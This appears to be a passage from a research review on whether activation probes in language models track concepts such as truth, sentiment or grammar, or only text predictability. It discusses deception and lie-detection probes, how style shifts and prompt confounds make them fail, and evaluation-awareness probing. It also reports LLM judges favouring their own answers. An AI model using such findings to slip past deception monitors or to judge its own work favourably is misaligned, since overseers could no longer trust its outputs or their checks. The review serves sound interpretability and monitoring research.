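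Wang and colleagues report that the estimates stayed fairly stable when they repeated the analysis at temperatures from 0 to 0.6. This doesn't answer the objection, since a bias caused by style would probably be stable too. Changing the temperature also hardly changed perplexity. On SCIDOCS, the gap between originals and rewrites shrank only from 0.41 to 0.38, and on the other two datasets it shrank even less. So most of the drop in perplexity came from the rewriting itself rather than the temperature.

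A better test would compare the change in relevance per unit of perplexity between originals and rewrites, which the regression already gives, with the same change between rewrites at different temperatures. If perplexity explains source bias, the two slopes should be similar. If the first is much steeper, something else about rewriting is probably raising the scores.

### Why a retriever might reward low perplexity

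Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. The retrievers they study start from models like BERT, which learn to fill in masked words, and further training then adapts them to search. Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ be the loss for filling in masked words and $\mathcal{L}_2$ the loss for retrieval, which falls as a relevant document's score rises. Their theorem relates the gradients of the two losses with respect to the document's token vectors $d$:

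$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_2}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_1}{\partial d}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Because every entry of $K$ is positive, a small change to the vectors that makes the words easier to predict would also raise the relevance score.

The retrieval score is the dot product of the averaged document and query vectors, so it rises fastest when the document vector moves in the direction of the query vector. If training has made the vectors of a relevant query and document point the same way, this is also the direction of the document's own average vector. Under the theorem's other assumptions, improving the prediction of masked words moves the document vector in much the same direction.

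Those assumptions are strong. The retriever must average its token vectors, the output layer's weight matrix must be semi-orthogonal, and training for search must preserve the relationship between the encoder and that layer. Wang and colleagues also replace the softmax, which normally turns a model's outputs into probabilities, with a linear function. The last step of the proof appears to need scaling factors that are equal for every token, which isn't among the stated conditions. The theorem gives a reason to expect some overlap between the two tasks, but it doesn't show how large the overlap is in a real retriever.

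Some empirical evidence supports the claim that perplexity biases retrievers' scores. Retrievers that were better at filling in masked words generally also ranked documents better, with one exception (Contriever). But this would also happen if good language modelling helps a retriever understand documents, so it doesn't establish the bias.

### Correcting the scores

If the regression is right, the estimated effect can be subtracted. Wang and colleagues do this with a method they call Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC). They estimate $\hat{\beta}_2$ from 128 samples of the DL19 training set, then adjust each document's score:

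$$\tilde{R} = \hat{R} - \hat{\beta}_2 P$$

Because $\hat{\beta}_2$ is usually negative, this raises the scores of documents with high perplexity. To measure source bias, they compare ranking quality for human-written and LLM-written documents and express the difference as a percentage of the average. Negative values favour LLM text and zero means no bias. Three of the six retrievers give an idea of the results:

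| Retriever | DL19, before → after | TREC-COVID, before → after | SCIDOCS, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | −23.7 → 5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → 29.2 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → 35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → 26.3 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → 1.6 |

CDC moved the bias towards human-written documents in all 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. In ten, it reversed the bias, and in five of those the new bias was larger than the old one. When ranking quality fell, it usually fell by less than 2 points, although BERT lost 7.8 points on TREC-COVID. A coefficient estimated on Llama-2's rewrites also shifted the results towards human-written documents when GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Mistral wrote the rewrites.

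CDC's success is weak evidence that perplexity caused the bias. Human-written documents had higher perplexity on average, so any correction that rewards high perplexity will favour them, whatever made the retriever prefer the rewrites. A similar correction to activations could also overshoot, as CDC did on SCIDOCS. BERT and ANCE had almost no bias there before the correction, and a coefficient estimated on different documents created a large one.

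These results concern retrieval scores, not the activations of a model that generates text. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity by having BERT fill in masked words, which isn't the same as predicting each token from the ones before it. They leave to future work embedding models that read text from left to right, as most LLMs do. *Perplexity-Trap* makes it more plausible that predictability influences what a probe measures, but doesn't show by how much.

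### Probes tested against likelihood and entropy

The most relevant experiment would test whether a probe trained on LLM-written pairs tracks the concept or predictability when the two conflict. The closest test comes from lie detection, where *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight existing linear probes for truth, lies or deception. A chat model usually assigns higher probability to true answers than to false ones, so a probe could learn likelihood and still appear to detect lies.

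To separate truth from likelihood, von Klinski and colleagues gave a model example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. After this context, the model assigned a higher probability to a false answer to the next question than to the true one. A probe that tracks truth should still mark the false answer as false, but a probe that tracks likelihood should mark it as true.

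Von Klinski and colleagues also built two similar tests. In one, truth conflicts with a false belief that a character privately holds. In the other, truth conflicts with following instructions. The model must put its answer in square brackets, but the correct sum appears in round brackets and a wrong one appears in square brackets. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. They conclude that many of the probes strongly track things like response likelihood or compliance with instructions.

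This is the best support for the view that probes learn predictability instead of the intended concept, because it measures likelihood with the studied model's own probabilities. But the likelihood test is partly confounded. The false answer is both more likely and rewarded by the scoring rule, so a probe that tracks compliance might fail because of the rule rather than the likelihood. The probes also weren't trained on original texts and LLM edits. Several earlier ones were trained on answers given under different system prompts, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive.

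Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflict with the instructions. This probe passed all three tests. So a linear probe can avoid these confounds if they aren't correlated with truth in its training data, as the two-direction model would predict.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found evidence against a related explanation, that deception probes might really measure the entropy of a model's predictions. Earlier research had reported that this entropy is higher when a model lies. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model family, and three datasets. Before collecting the data, he specified that if the explanation were right, probe scores would correlate with entropy above 0.8, and AUROC would drop by more than 0.10 after he removed the part of the signal that entropy explains.

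The strongest correlation between entropy and the probe's score was 0.454, which means they share about 21% of their variance. AUROC changed by at most 0.004, so the probe separates the groups almost as well without entropy.

This is good evidence that these particular probes don't depend on entropy. It is weaker evidence about surprisal, which entropy doesn't measure directly. Kumar also estimated entropy by converting intermediate activations into next-token predictions (the logit lens). The honest and deceptive examples differed by system prompt, so no editor had rewritten anything.

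The same experiments show why ruling out entropy isn't enough. In one dataset, the model gave the correct answer in 29–41% of the examples where the prompt told it to lie. The probe scored these almost exactly like real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 on the 4-billion-parameter model. It was probably detecting the deceptive prompt, or at most an intention to deceive, rather than whether the answer was false.

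Style mattered much more than entropy. When Kumar had the largest model answer in styles such as pirate talk or slang, the AUROC of probes trained on ordinary answers fell to chance. Adding four of the styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on four unseen styles back to 0.983. This fits the results in *SV-Detect*, where stylistic features separated edited from human text fairly well but average likelihood barely did.

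There is less evidence for other concepts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looks for signs that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct can tell a test from real use. It trained its probes partly on contrasting examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested the probes on benchmark questions and real users' requests, which probably also differ in predictability. A limited search found no study that checked whether an evaluation-awareness or sentiment probe trained on LLM-written pairs tracks the perplexity of its texts. The claim that predictability dominates in the film reviews is therefore still a plausible extrapolation from retrievers, detectors and lie probes.

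## The case that concepts can be separated from likelihood

Some probes still detect a concept in texts where it conflicts with likelihood, which they couldn't do if they measured only likelihood. Marks and Tegmark introduced such a test in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), while looking for a direction that represents truth in Llama 2. Most of the evidence since then comes from short sentences about facts, events or grammar, not from LLM-edited text.

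### True statements that are unlikely

Marks and Tegmark built simple statements from templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). As with the answers in the lie-detection tests, the true statements are usually more likely than the false ones. Adding "not" reverses this. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the statement false.

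The table gives the correlation between truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to a statement. The last column estimates how well a probe could distinguish true statements from false ones using only log probability. These estimates assume that log probabilities follow bell curves of equal width for true and false statements.

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability | Estimated AUROC of a pure likelihood probe |
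|---|---:|---:|
| City locations | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| City locations, negated | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Spanish translations, negated | −0.89 | below 0.01 |

A likelihood probe would look like an excellent truth probe on the plain statements but get almost every comparison wrong on the negated translations.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood directly. They had LLaMA-13B, an earlier model, generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, and ended each with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. The passages aren't statements of fact, so a probe can separate the two groups only by likelihood or something correlated with it. If truth probes were only detecting likelihood, the likelihood probes should identify true statements equally well.

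The probes distinguished true from false statements only where truth and likelihood agreed. They were accurate on the plain Spanish translations but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where true statements were less likely. How well such a probe works on new datasets also depends on its input. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on the same passages with Llama-3.1-8B and found that they were more accurate when their input was a different summary of the model's computation instead of its activations.

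Probes trained on truth passed the harder test: after training on the city statements and their negations, they classified 96–99% of the negated translations correctly. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared these published scores with those of a classifier that used only short sequences of characters and words from each statement. That classifier got 50%, which is chance, and a likelihood probe would have got nearly all of the negated translations wrong.

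*The Geometry of Truth* includes statements that compare numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Garg's wording classifier scored 0.97–0.99 on these without using any activations, so a high score from a probe trained and tested on them shows very little.

### The training data have to break the link

The successful probes were trained on data in which likelihood was a poor predictor of truth. Likelihood correlated positively with truth in the plain city statements and negatively in the negated ones, so its effects largely cancelled. In the two-direction model, including the negated statements shrinks the predictability term.

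Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised less well when trained only on the plain city statements, mainly because they did worse on the negated translations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model also represents "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, and that a probe can learn this instead of truth. The probes may also have just needed training examples containing "not".

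Pairs of original and LLM-edited reviews are more like the plain city statements than the negated ones. If the editor usually makes a text more predictable while making it more positive, the training data contain few pairs in which the more positive text is less predictable. The success with negated statements shows that a model can represent truth separately from likelihood, but it doesn't show that a probe will find the right representation when the training data rarely separate the two.

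The choice of layer also matters. In the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain city statements was roughly opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions became perpendicular in the middle layers and eventually lined up. A probe on an early layer could therefore learn association even if a later layer represents truth.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect what the model does. They asked Llama 2 to label Spanish translations as true or false, and tried to change its answer by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting it. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. All the directions below are mean differences.

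| Direction taken from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| City statements and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely passages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The likelihood direction worked surprisingly well, and in the 13B model it beat the direction from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in these translations, but they leave the question open. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would help, since pushing towards "likely" there should push towards "false". Until someone does this, the fact that a direction can change a model's answers is weak evidence that it represents truth.

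### Why training on prediction could produce a separate concept

Representing something other than predictability can help a model predict text. This counters the previous section's opening argument that a model trained to predict text should mostly represent predictability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a small artificial language in which each example contains two statements. Either both are correct or both have random noise in place of the right answer. A model that uses the first statement to tell whether the example is truthful can predict the second one better.

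In ordinary writing, too, someone who has made three false claims is fairly likely to make a fourth, so a model benefits from tracking truth even when the next false claim is quite predictable. A film reviewer's attitude is similarly useful to track because it affects the rest of the review.

Smaller models may not learn concepts such as truth well enough for probes to separate them from likelihood. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models. It also cautions that probes often pick up features that only correlate with the intended one.

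### Mean differences from minimal pairs

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used the same mean-difference method as many studies of edited text. They applied it to pairs of sentences that differ in how possible the described event is, such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). They expected sentence probability to fall from each category to the next, so likelihood should usually change along with the concept in the training pairs.

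They averaged the differences in activations at the final full stop, then used the resulting directions to rank pairs from three other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. This also held for pairs designed to mislead a model, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. In smaller models, sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable sentences.

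The directions also predicted people's judgements better than sentence probabilities did. Participants judged whether various events were possible, and Lepori and colleagues used either Gemma-2-9B's activations or its sentence probabilities to predict the share who would say yes.

| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cleaning a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
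| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Going five days without sleep | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Going five years without sleep | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The comparison is slightly unfair because the first prediction uses three directions and the second uses one probability. Still, probability barely distinguishes staying awake for five days from staying awake for five years.

This is encouraging for mean differences, since one-sided training pairs didn't reduce them to a measure of sentence probability. But a direction that mixes likelihood with the right concept could also outperform likelihood alone. For some concepts, likelihood and the concept can't be fully separated. For example, the direction from improbable to probable correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event was, which is close to what those categories mean.

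### A grammar probe trained on damaged sentences

A stricter test would include a task on which a likelihood probe should perform best. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg books and damaged those that were long enough by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They then trained a linear probe on the last token's activation to separate original from damaged sentences.

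A high score on more sentences like these would be ambiguous. Random words and scrambled phrases usually raise surprisal a lot, so a probe could score well by measuring surprisal, without learning anything about grammar.

The probe's performance on other kinds of error therefore matters more. Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested it on three English benchmarks, BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym. The errors in these benchmarks are often subtle, as in "The cats licked itself", and rarely resemble random damage. If the probe had only learned average surprisal, it should do about as well as average log probability. Each range below runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound of the 95% confidence intervals across six models.

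| Test | Probe | Average log probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLiMP, single sentences (AUROC) | 0.71–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA, single sentences (AUROC) | 0.74–0.82 | 0.62–0.70 |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences (AUROC) | 0.55–0.71 | 0.49–0.56 |
| BLiMP, matched pairs (accuracy) | 0.80–0.88 | 0.75–0.80 |

The advantage is smaller for matched pairs and almost disappears in one model, OLMo-3-7B. The sentences in a pair share most of their vocabulary and meaning, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects the error. Sentences judged one at a time also differ in topic and wording, which affect probability much more than grammaticality.

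Log probability instead beat the probe on pairs where both sentences were grammatical but one was less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A probe that measured surprisal should have done well on both tasks, so this is strong evidence that the probe had learned something closer to grammar.

The English-trained probe also worked to some extent in other languages. On a Russian benchmark, log probability scored 0.44–0.47 across four models, so the ungrammatical sentences were on average slightly more likely than the grammatical ones. The probe scored 0.58–0.65. As with the negated statements, likelihood conflicts with the concept being probed, though much more mildly.

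The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log probability (0.23–0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34–0.47 on CoLA and 0.09–0.30 on SyntaxGym). Even at 0.47, the two rankings share only about 22% of their variance. A perfect grammar probe should also correlate somewhat with log probability, because grammatical sentences tend to be more likely.

The activations did contain information about surprisal. Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained a separate linear regression on the last token's activation, and it explained 51–68% of the variation in average log probability. The grammar probe used activations from the same layer, so it could have relied on this information, but it mostly didn't.

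The probe might still be detecting spikes in surprisal. Inserted words and grammatical errors can both make one or two tokens very surprising, and averaging surprisal over the sentence hides this. The reversal on plausibility counts against this explanation, since an implausible word is often surprising too, but comparing the probe's output with each sentence's highest token surprisal would be a better test.

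### Evidence that the truth signal weakens

Haller and colleagues found a different problem: true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less predictable. They changed statements from four datasets in several ways:

- inserting, deleting or replacing one to five characters
- adding stray punctuation, at intervals from every 25 characters to every 5
- moving clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*
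- negating the statement
- translating it into French or Spanish with a dedicated translation model

For each version of a dataset, they trained and tested new probes and measured the average perplexity. They then fitted a line to show how AUROC changed as perplexity rose. They used a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), which measures the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers when asked whether a statement is correct.

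With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on True-False, a set of short factual statements. Their scores fell as perplexity rose, both on True-False and on the three question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural network | P(True) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
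| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

For True-False, the main text swaps the linear and neural-network values, but this makes little difference. The scale of the slopes is harder to interpret, because Haller and colleagues call them standardised, yet a standardised slope with a single predictor normally can't fall below −1. The slopes are therefore more useful for checking that scores fell than for judging by how much.

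The decline also varied between models. On True-False, the neural network's slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B but −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B, with a standard error of 0.07. Several of Gemma's slopes were zero or slightly positive, so the claim that truth representations degrade in every model is too strong.

Haller and colleagues checked whether perplexity reflects how familiar the text is from training. For OLMo, whose training data are public, they counted how often each six-token sequence in a statement appears in those data. Versions of True-False whose sequences were more common had lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69 across 12 versions) and were easier to separate by truth. The slopes of separability against these counts were 0.91 for the neural network and 0.36 for P(True). This makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of how the model scores text, although typos and punctuation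 both raise perplexity and break up common sequences.

### Predictability may not be the cause

Translation made true statements harder to separate from false ones without measurably raising perplexity, so something other than average predictability must explain its effect. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the scores of the activation probes.

Among the unmodified MMLU questions, those on marketing had a perplexity of 15.4 and an AUROC of 0.91, while those on college mathematics had a perplexity of 6.5 and an AUROC of only 0.52. Text can therefore be fairly unpredictable and still produce a clear truth signal. This doesn't show that high perplexity is harmless, because mathematics is presumably harder for the model.

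Damage to the text could also lower the scores by removing information. A typo in a name or number can make it unclear what a statement claims, and then no representation could recover whether it is true. Garg demonstrates the general problem using small models that estimate a quantity from noisy studies. When the data became less informative, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the best achievable $R^2$ fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe therefore did slightly better relative to what was possible, although its lower score looked like a failing representation.

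Haller and colleagues would need a similar ceiling to tell whether the alterations damaged the statements themselves or the model's representations of them. They could get one by asking people to judge the altered statements, for example, or by testing a much stronger model.

### A direction or a condition

Predictability can interfere with a probe in two ways. It can be a direction that the probe follows, so that predictable text scores as positive whatever its sentiment. Or it can be a condition that makes the concept itself harder to read. Adding a strength $a(s)$, which depends on surprisal, to the earlier sketch includes both:

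$$h(x) \approx a(s)\,c(x)\,v_c + s(x)\,v_s + r(x)$$

Suppose that the original review has $c = -1$ and the edited one has $c = +1$. If the remainders cancel, the mean difference is

$$d \approx (a_{\text{edited}} + a_{\text{original}})\,v_c + \Delta s\,v_s$$

A weaker concept signal shortens the first term, which turns $d$ towards predictability only if $d$ already has a predictability term. For example, when $v_c$ and $v_s$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $\Delta s = -1$ and both strengths are 1, $d = 2v_c - v_s$ and its cosine with the concept is 0.89. Halving both strengths gives $d = v_c - v_s$ and lowers the cosine to 0.71.

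Researchers could tell the two effects apart by keeping a probe fixed and changing only the predictability of the text. If the probe follows a predictability direction, the scores of positive and negative reviews should move the same way. If predictability affects the strength of the signal, the scores should move closer together or further apart. Polishing could then make positive reviews score as more positive and negative reviews as more negative.

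Haller and colleagues' method would miss a shift that moves all activations equally along $v_s$. They applied the same transformation to true and false statements, so such a shift would leave the AUROC unchanged. They also trained a new probe each time, which could adapt to the shift. Their results therefore don't conflict with the evidence from negated statements and grammar, which concerns what a probe's output tracks.

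### From short sentences to LLM edits

The tests with templates and minimal pairs are good evidence that models represent some concepts separately from likelihood. They are less informative about what a probe learns from LLM edits, because a researcher controls the single word that changes in a template, while an LLM editor may also change the style of the whole text.

Random damage is also quite unlike editing. It makes a sentence more surprising, often sharply at a few tokens, whereas LLM editing usually makes a text slightly more predictable. Haller and colleagues found that scores declined as text became stranger than normal, but they didn't test whether polishing text strengthens a concept signal.

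The grammar experiment is somewhat reassuring about trained probes. Among the undamaged sentences, average log probability had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.7 nats, depending on the model. Van Nuenen measured average shifts of only about 0.04 to 0.25 nats after LLM rewriting. If reviews vary as much as these sentences, relying on average surprisal would help a trained probe very little, though longer texts probably vary less.

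Translation is the most relevant of Haller and colleagues' transformations because it produces fluent text. It weakened the truth signal but left perplexity about the same, so an LLM rewrite could also weaken the signal without a detectable change in perplexity. But translation changes a text much more than most edits do. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases because it is hard to generate ones that keep the meaning and are unusual enough.

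*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) did test paraphrases. Using TruthfulQA questions, it found an "honesty" direction in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52–0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating a question into another language and back. The direction stayed fixed, unlike Haller and colleagues' probes, so the models may still have represented honesty in a way that it couldn't detect. Even so, a nearly perfect probe can depend heavily on wording that seems irrelevant to its concept.

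Researchers could build a film-review equivalent of the negated statements by choosing human-written positive reviews with high surprisal under the studied model and negative ones with low surprisal. A sentiment probe trained on GPT-4o's edits should still score the positive reviews higher. If it scored them lower, it would probably be tracking surprisal or something closely tied to it.

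## When the editor and the studied model come from the same family

An editor's text should be easier to predict for a model that resembles the editor. Members of a model family, such as Llama or Gemma, usually share an architecture and much of their training data. A researcher who studies one Llama model and edits the text with another may therefore see a larger shift in predictability than with an unrelated editor. Familiar text may also affect the activations in ways that surprisal doesn't capture.

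### Entropy plus divergence

Let $q$ be the probabilities from which the editor samples its next token, and $p$ the probabilities that the studied model gives the same tokens. The studied model's expected surprisal is

$$-\sum_t q(t)\log p(t) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where

$$H(q) = -\sum_t q(t)\log q(t), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_t q(t)\log\frac{q(t)}{p(t)}$$

$H(q)$ is the editor's entropy, which is low when the editor nearly always picks the same token. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, is zero if their predictions are identical and grows when the studied model gives low probability to tokens the editor often picks. Only the divergence depends on how closely the models are related.

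Suppose an editor picks among three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A related model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and an unrelated model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Model reading the text | Editor's entropy (nats) | Divergence (nats) | Expected surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The editor itself | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Related model | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 2.28 |
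| Unrelated model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.73 |

Switching to an unrelated studied model adds 0.18 nats per token here, but most of the expected surprisal comes from the editor's entropy, which is the same whichever model is studied. Text from a low-entropy editor can therefore be predictable to unrelated models too. If this editor always picked its most likely token, perplexity would fall from 2.73 to 2.50 for the unrelated model and from 2.28 to 1.67 for the related one, because both models also rank that token first. Text from a low-entropy editor could still have very high surprisal if the editor favoured tokens to which the studied model assigns low probability.

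Models within a family can also diverge quite a lot, especially when they differ greatly in size. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, had Llama-3.1-70B write step-by-step solutions to algebra problems, then scored the same solutions with four Llama models. The average perplexities ranged from 1.42 to 1.96. If the 70B model's surprisal on its own text is close to its entropy, the extra surprisal under a smaller model estimates the divergence between them. On solutions that reached a wrong answer, this estimate is about 0.05 nats per token for the 8B model, 0.17 for the 3B and 0.32 for the 1B. On correct solutions, it is at most 0.10. Zhou and colleagues scored the solutions only with Llama models, so their figures don't show whether surprisal would have been higher under an unrelated model.

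### The studied model doesn't see the editing prompt

The formula compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, but they usually predict it from different contexts. The editor's context includes the instructions and the original review, while the studied model's normally contains only the rewrite, so the divergence isn't zero even if the same model is used for both.

This can remove most of the advantage of familiarity, as Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) found with short news summaries in *LLM Self-Recognition*. They had four models each summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences, and compared these with the BBC's own summaries. One classifier used only the model's perplexity on each summary, and another was a linear probe on the model's activations, averaged over all tokens. The table gives AUROCs for telling a model's own summaries from human ones.

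| Model | Perplexity, with prompt and article | Perplexity, summary only | Activations, summary only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.997 | 0.323 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.992 | 0.479 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.971 | 0.523 | 0.986 |

With the prompt and article in context, each model assigned much lower perplexity to its own summaries than to human ones. Without them, perplexity did not distinguish the Llama models' summaries from human ones, and Ministral assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral's training data may have included the BBC summaries.

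A summary averages only about 30 tokens, and much of what makes it predictable is in the article. A rewritten review is longer, and its earlier sentences help a model predict the later ones, so leaving out the prompt probably matters less. Still, a researcher can't assume that a model's own edits will be especially predictable to it without the prompt.

The last column matters more for probes. The activations separated the two groups almost perfectly even where perplexity didn't separate them at all. This agrees with the results from *SV-Detect*, but here the model that read the text had also written it. Simple surface features don't explain the separation either. When Ardoin and colleagues removed capital letters and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

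### Do activations respond to family?

A probe can use a model's activations to distinguish that model's text from human text without detecting anything specific to the model, since the activations might be similar for all LLM text. Ardoin and colleagues tested this by giving each probe summaries from the other three models. The rows below show which model supplied the activations and the text used to train the probe, and the columns show which model wrote the test summaries.

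| Activations and training text | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.7% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.3% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.1% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 99.9% |

The Ministral probe was much less accurate on Llama text, but the Llama probes were at least as accurate on Ministral's text as on their own model's. A simple family effect could explain the first result but not the second. Ministral's summaries may just be easier to recognise. They averaged 44 tokens, compared with 26 for the human summaries and 27 to 31 for the Llama ones, so a probe that learned to recognise Ministral's summaries partly by length would do worse on Llama's.

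The design also can't separate the effects of the model that reads the text from those of the text used to train the probe, because each probe was trained on a model's activations for its own summaries. Training one probe on Llama's activations for Ministral's summaries, and another on Ministral's activations for Llama's summaries, would show which of the two causes the drop.

Ardoin and colleagues did find a trace that related models share, but they had planted it. They added one of two random vectors to a model's activations while it wrote, then trained a classifier to identify the vector from the activations of the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting text. The classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was as high as 0.99 on that model's own text. It was 0.80 to 0.85 on text from the base version of the same model and about 0.5, or chance, on text from Ministral.

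A model's internal state while writing can affect the text in a way that leads a closely related model to partly reproduce that state while reading. The failure with Ministral is less informative, because a random vector has no reason to have the same effect in a different architecture. In the Llama-3.1-8B models, the added vectors raised the text's average perplexity by only about 5 to 6%. Ordinary editing doesn't involve added vectors, but the result suggests that familiarity could affect activations without a noticeable change in perplexity.

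### Is familiarity just low perplexity?

Most research on this question concerns LLM judges, models that assess other models' answers. Many judges rate their own answers too highly, a tendency known as self-preference. These studies are indirect evidence about activations. A judge's verdict depends on its activations, but the activations can contain information that doesn't affect the verdict.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that low perplexity is the underlying cause of self-preference bias. They had eight models choose the better of two answers in Chatbot Arena conversations that people had already judged. GPT-4 had the strongest bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one.

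They then grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the judges they could test favoured the answer with lower perplexity, several more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, all but two judges were about as likely to choose an answer whether or not they had written it. On this view, a judge favours its own answers only because they are predictable to it, and would favour equally predictable answers from any source.

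That is fairly good evidence for the models tested, but most of them are old and weak by current standards. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge. They repeated part of the analysis with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured low perplexity more than people did, but none of the pairs contained those models' own answers. Wataoka and colleagues also never varied perplexity alone, so it may stand in for a style that the judges like.

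Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference persists among answers with similarly low perplexity. Their judges decided whether an answer met a specific requirement, such as passing a particular software test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed failed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

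For nine open-weight judges, they sorted all the answers by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each quarter. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the results were:

| Benchmark | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10–2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01–1.06 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89–1.03 |

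Only LiveCodeBench shows a substantial bias. A group containing a quarter of the answers is also wide enough that the judge's own answers could still have lower perplexity than the others in it. Length could also contribute, since self-preference on LiveCodeBench was much stronger for a judge's longest answers than for its shortest. The results make it less likely that perplexity explains all self-preference, but comparing individual answers with equal perplexity would be a stronger test.

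Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, provide more direct evidence that familiarity involves something other than low perplexity. They showed the model two texts, one of its own and one by a person or another model, and asked which it had written. The model's own text had much lower perplexity than human text in all four datasets, so choosing the more predictable text would have worked well. But the model's choices never correlated with perplexity above 0.16, and in most cases it would have done better by relying on perplexity alone.

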